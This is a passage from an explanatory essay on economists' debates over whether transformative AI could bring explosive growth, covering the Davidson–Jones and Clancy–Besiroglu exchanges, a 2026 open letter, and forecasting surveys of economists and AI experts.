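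One disagreement was about whether history offers a precedent for explosive growth. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, has some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on an early growth rate that nobody knows. If growth began at 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent plausible. In his view, history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson granted part of this but replied that an economist in 1600 would have seen growth rise by only 0.3 points. By Jones's rule, that economist would have dismissed the 3 percent growth that later arrived. One acceleration can't show whether growth rates tend to rise by a similar amount or by a similar multiple each time, so the argument is little more than a reason to consider 30 percent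 growth.

Jones also asked readers to picture 25 years of 30 percent growth. Income would be about 700 times as high (Jones rounds this to 1,000), whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson replied that this comparison understates past progress, because for most of history better technology supported more people instead of raising incomes. He preferred to say that ten years of 30 percent growth would roughly equal a century of 3 percent growth. Jones accepted the point and conceded that 30 percent growth seemed more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade. He found sustained growth at that rate very hard to believe, since a century of it would multiply income 250 billion times. His concession narrows the dispute considerably, because most definitions of explosive growth require such growth for only a year or a decade.

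His most original objection applies even if machines can do every task. Automation speeds up growth only if more machines then produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a thousand times as many of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and the traffic might make the trip slower. A faster trip requires a new invention, and research has its own delays. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for the collider to be built. The AK model leaves out this problem because it assumes that twice as many machines always produce twice as much output.

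Davidson suggested that much growth could come without new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to the higher figure would mean a hundredfold increase, or 18 years of growth at 30 percent. Jones answered that this is a different problem, since poor countries already fail to use existing technology, usually because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. Jones added that nobody had explained how AI would fix those. Davidson pointed out that skilled migrants earn high salaries even in poor countries, which suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of skill, which AI could supply.

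Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much output would rise if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity. Jones said income would rise by only 50 percent, while Davidson said output would quadruple. The same ceiling formula can give both results. Output quadruples if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is two thirds, and doubles if σ is 0.5. A 50 percent gain requires a σ of about 0.37, or a σ of 0.5 if AI takes over half of labour's tasks instead of half of all tasks. Growing at 30 percent a year, output would quadruple in a little over five years and rise by 50 percent in about a year and a half.

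Jones also expected doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist replacement politically. Davidson thought AI might do most of the work while a qualified human signed off on it. Jones replied that the human signature would then become the bottleneck. Korinek, who also reviewed the report, raised the possibility that output could keep growing very fast even after people had all they wanted, if it included what AI systems and robots consume.

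In 2021 Benjamin Jones did not see machine learning coming close to general cognitive ability, and he thought a different kind of AI would be needed. His doubt looks much less plausible now, but his argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it, and he has continued to develop that argument in his work on research and development.

### The 2023 debate in *Asterisk*

Two years later Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated the question in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Clancy is an economist who studies innovation and worked at Open Philanthropy. Besiroglu was associate director of Epoch AI and Erdil's co-author on the paper. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least ten years. Assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy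 put it at 10 to 20 percent. Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80 percent likely to arrive this century, so his overall estimate was roughly 50 percent.

When Clancy announced the debate in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, he acknowledged that "some pretty mainstream models" of growth imply the claim he was about to dispute. He objected that economists simplify their models to explain ordinary conditions, and that simplifications that are harmless in those conditions may be badly wrong in an economy that grows by 20 percent a year.

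Besiroglu argued that a few tasks that AI can't do would not prevent explosive growth, because automating three quarters of all tasks could still raise output tenfold or even a hundredfold. He concluded that a sceptic would need to show both that AI can't do a large share of tasks and that automation will take something like a century. The second requirement is too strict. By the formula in his paper with Erdil, output rises 16-fold if a quarter of tasks stay human and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. That is growth of 20 percent a year if spread over 15 years, but only about 7 percent a year over 40 years.

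Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. Some tasks need rare materials, while others need training data that nobody has recorded, so a robot might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice. Crops take time to grow, and fans prefer live concerts to perfect recordings. Some work is also zero-sum. If rival advertisers, political parties or companies in a patent dispute all employ far more intelligence, their efforts may cancel out.

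He stressed that no single obstacle would be decisive. If ten unrelated obstacles each protected 3 percent of the economy from automation, 30 percent would remain unautomated, which is more than Besiroglu's figure of a quarter. As automated products became cheap, the protected parts would account for a growing share of spending.

Besiroglu answered most of the individual objections. He argued that engineers could launch a hundred test rockets at once instead of one a year, and use simulations to avoid some tests altogether. He thought regulators would struggle to hold AI back because the cost of training a given system was falling by about 60 percent a year, a rate that would make it some 10,000 times cheaper after a decade. He also warned that if human labour lost most of its value and machines could suppress protests, the people who profited from AI might end up writing the rules.

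Clancy rightly called many of these replies speculative, but several of the obstacles he raised were speculative too. His stronger argument was that machines have taken over work for more than a century, and rising wages have always rewarded inventors for automating whatever remained, yet growth stayed near 2 percent. Besiroglu attributed the steady growth to the limits of earlier machines, which each did a narrow job and forced firms to reorganise around them. He argued that AI with human abilities could instead take over many tasks at once. Neither changed his estimate, although Besiroglu concluded that anything from 25 to 75 percent was defensible.

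### The NBER volume and the open letter

Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised an NBER conference devoted to the subject at Stanford in September 2025. The resulting book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contains sixteen studies, and its contributors include the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that Brynjolfsson asked the participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what follows for their own field. One description he offered was Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match the best human minds and work 10 to 100 times faster. Because the organisers did not ask whether this technology was likely, the book shows that prominent economists consider the scenario worth studying,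 but not that they expect it.

Most of the chapters are not about growth rates. Stiglitz and Maxim Ventura-Bolet ask whether anyone will still pay to produce original information once AI can pass it on perfectly. Others study monopoly, taxes that no longer depend on wages, and how people might find meaning without work. In the two chapters closest to this dispute, Restrepo describes an economy that grows in step with computing power once AI can do all valuable work, while Benjamin Jones argues that experiments, regulators and slow adoption would limit innovation even with unlimited intelligence. The editors write that these bottlenecks temper the more explosive predictions.

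The open letter "We Must Act Now" reached a much wider public on 13 July 2026. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised it with Tom Cunningham of METR, and more than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the signatories were economists. The Decoder lists Acemoglu, Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Within days the letter had nearly 2,000 signatures.

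Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the full statement, which is only a few sentences long. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They name large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and steer the technology so that it complements people.

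The letter gives no growth rate or probability but, read literally, it treats explosive growth as a real possibility. American income per person has risen about 20-fold in the past 150 years. A transformation that matched this rise in 20 years would require growth of 16 percent a year. But "transformation" might also refer to jobs or power instead of income, and the letter describes only what "may" or "could" happen. Acemoglu could therefore sign it without giving up his very low estimate of AI's effect on growth.

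Acemoglu signed for quite different reasons from Korinek. He described the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work, and wanted to redirect it. Korinek warned that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers. Axios attributes the broad support to the text being short and vague. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked that vagueness, asking how policymakers could build the right institutions before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Cochrane objects to acting early, and someone who expects very fast growth could still agree with him.

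### Economists at AI companies

Some economists who shape this debate now work for companies that sell AI. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia and heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic. Imas works at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the open letter. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to Newsday.

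The conflict of interest is obvious, but it can push forecasts in either direction. A company that needs money for data centres gains when investors expect an economic boom, but it may suffer if voters expect mass unemployment and demand regulation. The economists' published work also doesn't match their employers' views very closely. Imas and Anthropic's Peter McCrory both expect slower growth than Amodei does. Korinek does expect dramatic change, and told Cole that fully automated AI research might bring a singularity in as little as three years. But he was writing about explosive growth long before he joined Anthropic.

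Subtler influences are harder to rule out. AI companies probably prefer to hire economists who already take the technology seriously, and they also influence which questions get attention. Access to data may matter most, because the companies hold the best records of how people use AI, and the model of Korinek and colleagues relies partly on such records. Outsiders can usefully test how the model responds when they change the values based on these records, but they can't collect the same data.

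Academic and charitable work also has ties to organisations with a stake in AI or a position on it. The NBER programme behind the Stanford conference receives support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and from Microsoft, a large investor in AI. By October 2025 Besiroglu was running Mechanize, a company he had co-founded to help automate work, as Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* notes. Open Philanthropy, which has long worried about the dangers of advanced AI, published Davidson's report and paid for the largest survey of economists' forecasts. It also employed Clancy, the sceptic in the *Asterisk* debate, so it has funded people on both sides.

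### What economists expect

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of eminent economists whether adopting AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains, though he thought official statistics would understate them at first. Acemoglu said that there was huge uncertainty and that the applications needed for large effects did not yet exist. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley suggested that AI might lower productivity if people learned less. In an earlier poll that Clancy cited in 2023, 20 percent of economists thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, while 61 percent were uncertain.

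Such polls reveal little about economists' views on explosive growth, because an economist who expects annual growth to rise by half a percentage point and one who expects it to rise by 15 points could both call the increase "substantial". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, therefore asked for numerical forecasts. Its survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, took respondents about eight hours on average. The institute paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best explanations. The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

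Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. Of the 69 economists, 24 worked on AI and 43 on growth and technology. Only two belonged to the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates, so the results can't show what the famous signatories of the open letter expect. The participating economists were also younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for experience and location, but this changed the results little.

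Respondents forecast the growth they expected, and then growth under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and costs no more than human work does today. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They gave 47 percent to a moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and 39 percent to a slow one.

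| Median forecast of US growth per year | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A forecast of 2.5 percent already includes some effect from AI. Eight of nine comparable forecasts by governments, banks and other institutions lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. Even the forecasts for rapid progress are far below explosive growth. The last column is the most informative because growth between 2025 and 2029 comes before most of the change in the rapid scenario. Even after machines have been better than people at most work for nearly two decades, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent. Korinek and Suh's model gives 18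 percent once machines can do every task. The typical view is still Simon's, which combines very capable machines with ordinary growth.

Economists were far less sure about growth under the rapid-progress scenario than under the others. Their median 80 percent range for 2045–2049 ran from 1 to 7 percent. When the researchers pooled everyone's uncertainty, the top tenth of the distribution began at 8.4 percent.

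In the researchers' overview of the survey, the economists' explanations mostly concern the economy rather than the technology. They mentioned the decades that passed before electricity and personal computers raised productivity, the time it takes to build power plants, ageing populations and trade wars. Several noted that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, for example if much of the growth took place in space.

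### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts differ mainly because people have different expectations about AI, and that most people agree on the economics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which splits the variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts, contradicts this.

| Source of variation in forecasts of GDP growth | Share |
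|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

By this measure, economists' disagreement over how a given level of AI would affect growth is about 50 times as large as their disagreement over how fast AI will improve. The result for 2045–2049 is similar.

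However, the last figure is small largely because these economists expect AI progress to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises a forecast by just 0.13 points. If the same economists expected 15 percent growth under rapid progress, the same change would raise their forecasts by about 1.7 points. So the finding applies to a group that mostly rejects the explosive models, and it doesn't show that expectations about AI would be unimportant among people who accept them.

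The scenarios are also broad, so two economists considering the rapid scenario may picture different machines, such as excellent robots or clumsy ones. The calculation then counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because in their written explanations the economists mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks than in robotics.

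The researchers also mention anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, as a possible reason for the moderate forecasts. The survey page displayed historical growth prominently next to each question, which may have pulled every forecast towards 2 percent. The much higher figure that Korinek and colleagues derived from the public's expectations about AI also suggests that the form of the question matters. The institute compared its results with those of another expert panel from February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress was more likely but made similar economic forecasts. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a settled belief that growth doesn't depend much on AI. A survey that randomly hid the historical data from half of the respondents would distinguish between the two explanations.

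### Why the arguments change so few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent.

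In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Clancy returns to the question three years after his debate with Besiroglu. The article describes this tournament and a later study in which 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to state the other side's case in a way that side would accept. Their forecasts didn't converge either, though the study was mainly about the risk of catastrophe, not growth.

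These results count against ignorance as the simplest explanation for the gap. Benjamin Jones and Davidson also disagreed despite understanding each other's models well. Still, Krugman writes in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* that economists in general don't know enough about the technology, and that technologists are not great at economics. The two groups also seldom meet. When Charles Jones lectured on AI at Berkeley, hardly any economists with doctorates came, according to the blog Future Economist. More contact would probably clear up some misunderstandings.

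Clancy's explanation is that "our arguments are weak". Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces either an explosion or ordinary growth depending on the assumptions, and it can't be used to determine which assumptions are right. Weak evidence should change people's minds only a little, so they stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

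Under Bayes' rule, two people who see the same new evidence can still end up far apart if one initially puts the chance of explosive growth at 2.5 percent and the other at 25 percent.

| How much more likely the evidence is if explosive growth is coming | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 2.5% | 25% |
| 2 times | 5% | 40% |
| 10 times | 20% | 77% |
| 100 times | 72% | 97% |

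Weak evidence changes both people's estimates without bringing them closer. Even fairly strong evidence can widen the gap in percentage points, and it takes overwhelming evidence to make them agree.

This explanation fits much of the record, but not all of it. The superforecasters in the tournament halved their estimate, whereas both groups would have stayed roughly where they were if they had simply found the arguments weak. The two groups seem to have weighed the same discussion differently, perhaps because the superforecasters found the sceptical arguments stronger than the AI experts did, or because the superforecasters moved towards each other after seeing that most of their colleagues had given low numbers.

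Starting beliefs also don't explain why people who accept the same equations choose different inputs. Coey attributes the divide largely to economists' belief in weak links. The exchange between Davidson and Benjamin Jones supports this, since much of their disagreement about services depended on σ, which economists can try to measure. Starting beliefs and weak links are compatible explanations, because people rely on experience when the measurements are poor. An economist who has studied a century of steady growth will find a low σ natural, while an engineer who has watched AI improve every few months will expect the remaining human tasks to disappear quickly.

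The gap between economists and AI experts may also be smaller than it looks. In Cunningham's chart of published forecasts, reproduced in Asterisk, almost all economists expect growth below 3 percent, while people close to the AI industry expect as much as 30 percent. Yet the AI experts in the institute's survey gave the same median forecast as the economists for the next few years, and a median of only 5.3 percent for 2045–2049 if AI progresses rapidly. The survey reached ordinary researchers and engineers, whereas the chart covers people who felt strongly enough to publish. Only 52 AI experts took part, so the survey may have missed those with the most extreme expectations. Still, it found more disagreement within each group than between the two.

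AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful that evidence can narrow the dispute. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, and the commentary attributes this range to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. By the arithmetic above, one good year for productivity would not reconcile the two sides, because a sceptic could reasonably see it as another 1990s boom. Several years of growth above 10 percent would be much harder to dismiss.
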